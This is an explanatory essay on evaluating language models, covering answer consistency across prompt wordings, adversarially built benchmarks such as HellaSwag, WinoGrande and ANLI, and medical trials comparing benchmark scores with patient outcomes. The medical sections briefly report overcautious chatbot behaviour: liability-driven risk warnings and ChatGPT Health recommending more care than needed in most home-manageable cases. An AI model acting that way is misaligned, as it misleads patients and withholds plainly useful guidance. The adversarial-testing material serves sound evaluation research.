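Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that very high performance on a task reliably indicates consistency on it. They suggest that models may be ready for use on older, easier tasks that researchers have abandoned. They also mention healthcare and safety as areas where consistency matters as much as accuracy.

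### Does the evidence support it?

The comparison with chance is less impressive than it looks. It treats a model's 24 answers to an item as independent, like 24 tosses of a biased coin. With an accuracy of 96%, the chance of 24 right answers in a row is

$$0.96^{24} \approx 0.38$$

But a model's errors cluster on the hard items rather than spreading evenly. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 reviews right, and on the other ten it is right 60% of the time, depending on the form. Its accuracy is 96% and its consistency is about 90%, far above the 38% baseline, even though its answers to the ten hard reviews vary almost at random. Any model that finds some items harder than others tends to beat this baseline, so beating it is weak evidence that the model has become robust.

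Consistency of 81% to 94% on film reviews, the easiest task in the study, means that 6% to 19% of the reviews received differing answers. Using 24 forms makes the test demanding. If every answer had just a 1% chance of being the odd one out, about 21% of the items would count as inconsistent. Some of the variation may also be unrelated to the form of the question, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Giving each model one form 24 times would show how much of the inconsistency comes from chance.

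The 92.4% figure mainly reflects the large differences between tasks. Average accuracy was 97% on film reviews and 45% on graduate-level science, and models were unsurprisingly more consistent on film reviews. But people choosing a model usually compare several with similar scores on one task, and those models can still differ in consistency. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within one point of each other on BoolQ, at about 94%, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller one on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues themselves report this as evidence that models differ.

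A model can also be consistently wrong, so consistency means little unless accuracy is reported with it. On the financial questions about tables, Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate of the 14 models, at 4%, and the most consistent. That benchmark measures consistency by how much a model's score on each item varies between forms, so a model that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that the type of change hardly matters, because none of their changes had more than a tiny effect on average scores. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change, as when a new phrasing corrects five answers and spoils five others. The researchers also didn't test typing errors or changes in the order of the options, which caused some of the largest drops in the other studies.

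They acknowledge that they did not test closed models or changes designed to make a model fail. (Writing whole test items against a particular model is a separate method.) The other 2026 studies offer some evidence on closed models, and it doesn't fit the idea that a model that has mastered a task will answer consistently. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on Physical IQA, but a few wrong letters lowered its score by 16 points.

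*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample. In its tests, models predict what a short program will do. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original items. On altered versions, GPT-5.2 lost nearly 20 points while Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed. When the altered input made the program crash, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano did so 72% of the time. Naming an error is a different task from predicting a normal result, so the error-naming figures don't strictly test consistency. But the two models' nearly identical scores on the original items did not reveal any of these differences.

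Romanou and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can infer robustness from an average score. They divide the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts. One comes from some items being harder than others, and the other from the same item going right in one form and wrong in another. Their brittleness score is the second part as a share of the whole:

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{\text{average variance within items}}{\text{total variance}}$$

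Brittleness, the share of total variance that occurs within items, was about half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the two commercial models. However, this score depends heavily on accuracy. For example, one model might get nine items in ten right in every form and the tenth right in half of its forms. Its within-item variance is 0.025 and its total variance is 0.0475, so its brittleness is 53%. A second model also gets one item in ten right in half of its forms, but of the other nine it always gets five right and four wrong. Its within-item variance is the same, but its total variance is 0.2475, so its brittleness is only 10%. The more accurate model therefore looks five times as brittle, although both have the same consistency. Consistency, the share of items that a model gets right in every form or wrong in every form, is 90% for both and is easier to interpret.

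Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are probably right about the general trend, since models do answer more consistently on tasks that are easy for them. But the exceptions are large enough that anyone planning a high-stakes use should measure consistency on that specific task. This takes fairly little work because it requires no answer key. A hospital could test a model on several hundred of its own cases, each worded in a few realistic ways, and count how often the answer changes. That would be enough to distinguish 80% consistency from 95%, but showing that dangerous changes almost never happen would take far more cases.

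## Can test items be chosen to defeat models, and does that measure better?

Researchers can build a test from items that a particular model gets wrong. In adversarial filtering, a program removes or replaces items that are easy for the model. In adversarial data collection, people write new items while checking the model's answers for mistakes. Both methods produce tests that are hard for the models available at the time, but a harder test doesn't necessarily measure the intended ability better.

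### Replacing the easy endings

Researchers introduced adversarial filtering with SWAG, the forerunner of HellaSwag. Each item has one real ending and three that a language model wrote, and the builders keep a large stock of spare machine-written endings. The filter then works as a loop:

1. Split the items at random into two parts.
2. Train a classifier on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
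3. Run the classifier on the other part, and replace the machine-written endings that it spots easily with spare ones.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

SWAG's classifier combined four simple models of style, which used clues such as an ending's length and its common words. According to *SWAG* (2018), the classifier's accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance. But BERT came close to the human score within months, and Zellers and colleagues found that it had largely learned to recognise machine-written text. When they trained and tested BERT without the start of the scene, it still scored 74.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%.

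A stronger classifier alone would not have fixed SWAG. With BERT as the classifier, accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model settled at about 75%, because even the spare endings were easy to recognise. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, accuracy fell below 30%. Zellers and colleagues therefore used GPT to write HellaSwag's wrong endings and BERT to filter them.

The filter could also make items too hard for people. On the items from video captions, it lowered BERT's score to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the remaining "wrong" endings were plausible. Workers then spent several rounds replacing wrong endings that seemed realistic, until people scored 94%. Later audits found that many faulty items still got through.

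### Removing the easy questions

For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AfLite, a filter that needs less computation and only removes items, so it requires no spare ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 checked questions, discarded those 6,000, and used the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.

In each round, the program trains 64 simple classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers. Each classifier learns from 10,000 randomly chosen questions and makes predictions for the rest. Every question e then gets a score:

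$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } e}{\text{all predictions for } e}$$

A question's score is the share of the classifiers tested on it that answer correctly, so 40 right out of 50 gives 0.8. The program removes the 500 highest-scoring questions, if they all score at least 0.75, and starts again. It stops when fewer than 500 questions score that high or too few remain to train the classifiers. This left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000.

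In one pair of questions that AfLite removed, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can answer by matching the positive word with the thing he loves and the negative word with the thing he ignores. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AfLite's ability to catch such patterns without knowing them in advance as an advantage over earlier methods. But a person would probably answer the monkey question much the same way, so the filter can also discard fair questions.

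When each benchmark was released, the best model trailed people by about 48 points on HellaSwag and 15 on WinoGrande. The HellaSwag gap lasted almost four years, until March 2023, when OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, against 95.6% for people. GPT-4 still trailed people on WinoGrande, perhaps partly because some of the questions are faulty.

### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, an entailment test whose items people wrote to fool a model. Online workers received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction". Each worker wrote a hypothesis with that answer and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third settled any disagreement.

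One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new items and had workers try to fool that one.

| Round | Model to fool | Passages | Hypotheses that fooled it, after checking | Average time per confirmed mistake |
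|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models with more training | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides | 8.6% | 4.7 minutes |

Over all three rounds, the models disagreed with the writers on 18.5% of the hypotheses, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these as model mistakes. An expert later judged 3% to 4% of a sample of the finished items to be ambiguous or debatable.

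The test sets contain 3,200 items, all confirmed model mistakes. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models with different training. Guessing would score 33.3% on ANLI.

| Model | ANLI training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (the model to fool in round 1) | None | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT | Rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
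| RoBERTa (the model to fool in round 3) | Rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | All three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet | All three rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

ANLI still contains shortcuts. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, barely below the model that also read the passages. Nie and colleagues plausibly attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the items, but both scores are well above guessing, so the writers must have left some clues in the hypotheses. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 42% to 43% on the ANLI rounds and 54% on MultiNLI. ANLI therefore has weaker clues than MultiNLI, at least of the kind such a classifier can find.

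### ANLI scores since then

Progress on ANLI has been slow for a benchmark from 2019. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions in *Lost in Inference*. Even the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored below 70% on round 3. The researchers also read 40 of that model's errors on MultiNLI and found every one at least somewhat open to interpretation, so much of the remaining error on MultiNLI may be disagreement over the answer key.

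Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the latest broad comparison, testing eight models in November 2026. The ANLI figures are averages of the three rounds.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
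| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |

The two OLMo models show that ANLI can still separate models that MultiNLI can't. They were trained on the same data, and the larger one leads by half a point on MultiNLI and 10 points on ANLI. Grok's lead over Qwen is less certain because Grok answered only the first 400 items of each task. The table leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and ANLI may not separate those.

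Small models have plenty of room to improve. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six models with up to 30 billion parameters on round 3. With solved examples in the prompt, the models' best F1 scores, averaged over the three answers, ranged from 50 to 67.

A low score on an adversarial test may not be due only to poor reading. The same study also used Beat the AI, a reading test whose writers tried to fool a model. Phi-4 scored 42 on it without examples and 66 with 51 short examples. On ANLI, examples raised the same model's score by only about two points. The large gain on Beat the AI probably came partly from learning how long an answer the scoring rule expects, which has little to do with reading skill.

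### Dynabench

Facebook AI turned the method into a public website, Dynabench, in 2020. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the site's first four tasks: entailment, reading comprehension, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Visitors wrote items, saw a model's answer at once and could look up which words had influenced it. Other people then checked the items. Facebook AI promised "steadily evolving benchmarks that won't saturate" in *Dynaboard* (2021).

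The hate speech task came closest to the intended cycle. Trained analysts wrote items over four rounds, and the researchers retrained the model after each one. For about half the items in the later rounds, the analysts made a small edit that reversed the right answer, as in a contrast set. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and did better than the models HateCheck's builders had tested.

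*Dynatask* (2022) added tools for setting up new tasks on the Dynabench platform. MLCommons, an association known for its speed tests of AI hardware, then formed a group to develop the platform. A notice on Facebook Research's *Dynabench* code page directs contributors to MLCommons. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page describes Dynabench as the basis of the group's work on new ways to build benchmarks.

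ANLI, an entailment benchmark meant to be updated as models improved, has in effect become another fixed benchmark. Dynabench began a fourth round, but the 2024 and 2026 studies above all used the original three.

Cost is one obstacle to new rounds. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an item at about $1.00 for ANLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. The cost also rises as models improve, because workers need more attempts to fool them. ANLI's workers wrote five or six hypotheses for each confirmed model mistake in round 1 and about twelve in round 2.

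### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the standard benchmarks had failed but reject this remedy. They want a benchmark to meet four criteria:

- A better score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task, across the full range of language that the task involves.
- The answer key should be reliable, and the benchmark should handle ambiguous items properly.
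- The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
- The benchmark should not reward models for harmful social bias.

Adversarial selection works against the first criterion because it removes items that the chosen model already handles well. If that model handles negation perfectly, the finished test may contain hardly any negation, and a later model that handles it badly would lose almost no points. Bowman and Dahl add that developers can rank higher on such a test with a model that makes different mistakes from the chosen model rather than fewer.

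Suppose, as an extreme case, that model A gets 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary items wrong, and researchers build a test from exactly those 1,000.

| Model | Errors on the ordinary items | Errors on the 1,000 selected items | Ordinary score | Score on the selected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 0% |
| B | 1,000 | 500 | 99% | 50% |
| C | 5,000 | 300 | 95% | 70% |

In ordinary use, model A is right 99% of the time and model C makes five times as many mistakes, yet model C ranks first on the test. Model A's score of zero therefore doesn't measure how often it fails.

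On round 3 of ANLI, the RoBERTa model that the item writers had been trying to fool scored 20.4%, while BERT trained on the same two rounds of data scored 33.4%. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa led BERT by almost five points.

To turn an adversarial score into a failure rate, researchers would need to know how common such items are in ordinary use. If q is their share, the overall error rate is

$$E = q\,e_{\text{hard}} + (1-q)\,e_{\text{other}}$$

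Suppose a model gets 50% of hard items and 0.1% of the others wrong. If 2% of ordinary questions are hard, it fails on about 1.1% of all questions. If 10% are hard, it fails on about 5.1%. The adversarial score is 50% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

Selecting items that a model appears to get wrong also selects items with errors in the answer key. If 2% of the candidate items have a wrong answer in the key and a model gets 95% of the sound items right, its answers will differ from the key on 4.9% of all items because the model is wrong and on up to 2% because the key is wrong. Nearly 30% of the selected items could then be faulty, unless people check them as ANLI's checkers did.

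Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary tests. They suggest having experts add items to fill gaps, as in contrast sets, and paying workers extra for avoiding overused words. But their third criterion, statistical power, is expensive to meet this way. They estimate that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. A set of 500,000 entailment items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. A small test of hard items can reveal differences between strong models much more cheaply, which is the best argument for using adversarial selection to compare them.

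### The case for looking for failures

Kiela and colleagues reply that the worst case matters more than the average one for systems in critical use. A test designed to find failures is meant to be unrepresentative, as a crash test is of normal driving. If a hospital's model misreads "no history of seizures", one confirmed example shows that the problem exists, whatever the model's average score.

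They accept that writers may exploit one model's quirks. They suggest using several models of different designs, testing new models on every past round, and including ordinary items. They concede that these steps can't fully account for models that don't exist yet. ANLI followed this advice only in part, because the models used in rounds 2 and 3 were all versions of RoBERTa with different random starting points.

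The evidence suggests that the bias against the chosen model is real but often fades. It was large when Nie and colleagues tested the same model that the writers had faced. After RoBERTa had trained on all three rounds, it trailed XLNet by only two to four points on the later ones. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the models used to filter the items, BERT and RoBERTa, still had the best scores at release. The bias should matter even less for models from 2026, since none of them were used to choose the items in 2019. These tests still have gaps in coverage, and their scores still have no established link to failure rates in ordinary use.

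The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Bowman and Dahl would welcome contests, held alongside an ordinary benchmark, that compare how hard it is to find valid items that fool each of several systems. Each model would have its own attackers, so none would gain an advantage from having been left out when the items were chosen.

### Newer ways to keep tests hard

Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of expert-level questions, used similar selection. Its builders sent questions to expert reviewers only after leading models had failed them. In Akhtar and colleagues' leaderboard data, it separated the five best models far more clearly than did LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions. The two benchmarks cover different subjects, so this doesn't show that selection caused the difference.

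Other builders generate items and control the difficulty directly. For *SATBench* (2025), a program creates sets of logical conditions, and a language model turns them into story puzzles. The model being tested must say whether all the conditions can hold at once, and conventional software checks the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65.0% on hard puzzles with no solution, where guessing would score 50%. That model is now out of date, but the builders can generate harder puzzles without aiming them at any particular model.

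*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), whose tasks include filling gaps in proofs, explicitly rules out adversarial tricks and model quirks as sources of difficulty. It treats a benchmark as obsolete only when most models score above 90%, not when just the best two or three reach about 95%. That rule is sensible for comparing a wide range of models, but it doesn't help someone choose between the best two.

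Programs can also search for alterations to existing items that make a model fail. Romanou and colleagues did a simple version of this by reporting only the most harmful of several alterations, and their paraphrases separated GPT-5 from Claude Opus 4.5. As with ANLI, the result depends on how much searching is done. A program that tries a thousand alterations will find more failures than one that tries ten on the same model, so a comparison is fair only if every model faces the same amount of searching.

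## Do high test scores carry over to high-stakes use?

The best evidence on this question comes from medicine, because researchers can run randomised trials and follow what happens to patients. Many people also already use chatbots for health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had done so in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

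### 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested whether language models help ordinary people make such decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

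The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

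| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a model | about 47% | no significant difference from people with a model |

The 47% is an estimate from the published odds, which were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among people using a model. On this measure, access to a model left people worse off. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

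The gap between 94.9%, the three models' average when tested alone, and 34.5% probably overstates how much worse the participants did. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and people using the models listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that measure, and people using them scored about 13 points lower. Most of the participants' errors would have happened even if they had copied the model's answer.

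### Where the information was lost

A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. That is about 26 points lower than when the models received the whole scenario. The share of people who included a relevant condition in their final answer was lower by at least another 34 points.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out some of the information, and only seven of those people added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully say.

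The second loss is harder to blame on the users. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing well when about two-thirds of the suggestions are irrelevant.

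The models also made plain mistakes. One gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but only one got the right advice, which was to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed it

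Bean and colleagues also gave the three models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. MedQA is a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. Across the 30 pairings of three models and ten scenarios, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for level of care in 26 and for naming conditions in all 30. In several pairings, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

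*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers a convincing explanation. The writer of an exam question has already organized the case by selecting and describing the relevant symptoms. Patients must do this themselves before a model can help them, and exams don't test that stage.

Some developers have a second language model play the patient in tests. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They also behaved too uniformly. For level of care, all ten runs were right or all ten were wrong in 26 of the 30 pairs. For naming conditions with GPT-4o, a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with an estimated change of −0.1 points in the human score, with a margin of 3.4 points. Perfect prediction would have meant a ten-point rise.

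These results are weaker evidence about benchmarks in general than they may seem. Each estimate is based on ten scenarios, so there could still be a modest relationship. The analysis also tests whether exam scores predict which scenarios go wrong, whereas a health service choosing between models would want to know whether people do better with a model that has a higher exam score. Three models are too few to determine that.

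### Newer models and trained users

The study took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are well behind those of late 2026. No one seems to have repeated it since with newer models and members of the public. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

Indirect evidence suggests that models are improving. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models on 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. Three versions of GPT-5 avoided at least 39% of them, and GPT-4o avoided at most 15%. Low scores are expected on a test built from known mistakes, but the difference between generations is large. Better answers in conversation should mean fewer wrong suggestions, which would reduce the second loss in Bean and colleagues' study.

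Users with some training can benefit a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students worked on written cases, half of them randomly assigned to use a language model. The students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. These students had the whole case in writing and knew the vocabulary, so they were in a much better position than someone with a headache and no medical knowledge.

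### Doctors and models on written cases

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) collects recent comparisons of models with doctors. The table shows seven of the results. A dash means the summary gives no result for doctors working with the model.

| Model and year of publication | Task | Doctors | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
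| GPT-4, 2025 | Treatment decisions, five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| PaLM 2, 2025 | Right diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| PaLM 2, 2025 | Diagnosis after a text chat with an actor | 66% | – | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2026 | Appropriate plan after a first visit, text chat with an actor | 72% | – | 95% |
| o1, 2026 | Diagnosis of 76 real emergency patients from their records | 55.3% | – | 67.1% |
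| GPT-4o and o1-preview, 2026 | Diagnosis from past hospital records, 311 cases | 78.1% | – | 87.8% |

The models, all of which are now old, scored higher in every comparison. This pattern is too consistent to be due to chance, although some individual results are imprecise. With 76 emergency patients, each score has a margin of error of about 11 points.

How much doctors gain from a model's help varies a lot with the task, and possibly with how each study presented the model's advice. In the first row, doctors gained only 2 of the 18 points that separated them from GPT-4. People often cite this result as proof that doctors waste a model's help. In the second row they gained 7.3 of 8 points, and in the third about half of the difference.

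All of these studies favoured the models to some extent. In the chats with actors, doctors had to work by text message, which they weren't used to, and they couldn't examine anyone. The written cases already contained the clues needed for a diagnosis. Most importantly, the scores measure whether experts approved of the answers, and no patient's treatment depended on those answers.

### General models and specialised medical tools

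A buyer might expect a product made for doctors to be safer than a general chatbot. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found the opposite with 1,000 test items. The version that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 used newer models. According to heise's *Medicine*, it compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two tools for medical professionals, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

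| Test | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions | up to 97.4% (Gemini) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Open-ended health conversations | 77.0% (Claude) to 88.0% (GPT) | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on a third test, made from questions that doctors had asked in practice.

The exam result is the least informative because the questions are public and any of the systems may have trained on them. The conversations come from HealthBench, which OpenAI built, so OpenAI's first place needs to be confirmed on a test built by someone else. Google's and Anthropic's models didn't have that advantage, but they also scored more than 14 points higher than the medical tools.

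The preprint Real-POCQi reached the opposite conclusion, putting OpenEvidence ahead on all five of its measures. *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post by another vendor, iatroX, points out that the preprint took its questions from OpenEvidence's users. The two studies also used different graders and model versions. Doctors choose a tool partly for the kind of question it handles well, so a test built from questions asked by one product's users may favour that product. A hospital would learn more by comparing the systems on questions from its own staff.

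### Is there a "knowledge–practice gap"?

Gong and three colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025). Leading models scored 84% to 90% on knowledge tests, 45% to 69% on tests closer to medical practice, and 40% to 50% on safety assessments. They concluded that exam scores are a misleading guide to whether a model is ready for clinical use.

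These percentages are poor evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right, because they come from different tests with different scoring rules. A model that scores 60% on an exam got four questions in ten wrong, while one that scores 60% on HealthBench earned 60% of the points on doctors' checklists, and a good answer can miss some of those points. A practice test can also have harder questions. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% on HealthBench conversations in the later comparison, which suggests that part of the gap was due to the limits of earlier models, although the two figures may not cover the same items.

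The review cites an earlier survey of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine, which found that only 5% used data from real patient care.

### What happened to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large trials that measured patients' health. The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work of doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes and warns of possible mistakes. The tool ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 participating patients.

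Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, a thorough note and an appropriate treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each.

The two groups of patients showed no clear difference in health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and once the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish whether the tool reduces treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone.

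Such a trial could easily miss a real benefit. Most of the patients had infections, and about 98% in each group had no treatment failure. Detecting a drop in failures from 2.0% to 1.7% would take more than 30,000 patients per group. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear, such as those of catching a heart defect, which can last for years. Michigan Public describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with prompting a referral that confirmed a defect.

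Professionals in the trial also often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts judged that the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified 71.6% of the time.

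*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to one hospital in China. Half of the eligible patients could use a chatbot before seeing their doctor, but only 17% of them did. Even so, offering the chatbot lowered the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

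The effect matched the chatbot's advice, which warned about risks in 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of legal liability, though their experiment can't show why the model behaved this way. They found no sign of worse short-term health, but patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. A benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong would detect none of this, because every warning could be medically correct.

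### Emergency triage and the cost of a mistake

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its triage, meaning its decisions about how soon someone needs care, on 60 cases written by doctors, each in 16 variants. ChatGPT Health failed to send the patient to an emergency department in 52% of the emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench*, it also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

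The first figure, 52%, is 33 of the 64 variants of only four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that these four were the only undisputed emergencies among the 60 cases, two of severe asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong in their basic versions.

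They then gave all 60 cases to six other models from early 2026. The original test made the model pick one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. In this format, the six models failed to send the four emergencies to hospital 17% of the time. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when they kept the new wording but asked for a letter again.

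The models' free answers did not necessarily give worse advice. All the answers that counted as failures told the patient to get care the same day, but the graders had to fit them into a category that meant "within 24 to 48 hours". In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results show that a failure rate based on a single format is unreliable, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health's advice is safe, because the study did not test it.

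Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, suspected another cause. Whether to send someone to hospital depends on how likely an emergency is and on how much worse it is to miss one than to send someone needlessly. Let p be the probability of an emergency, and let r be the cost of missing one divided by the cost of a needless visit. Sending the patient is the better choice when

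$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to about 17% if a missed emergency is five times as bad, and to about 9% if it is ten times as bad. Two models with the same medical assessment, a 20% chance of an emergency, can therefore give opposite advice if their thresholds differ.

Yamin and colleagues asked models separately for the probability of an emergency and for a decision, using the cases from the original study. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with false alarms in about 10%. OpenAI's documentation reportedly named GPT-5-mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health. GPT-5-mini's probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency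 was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without more false alarms.

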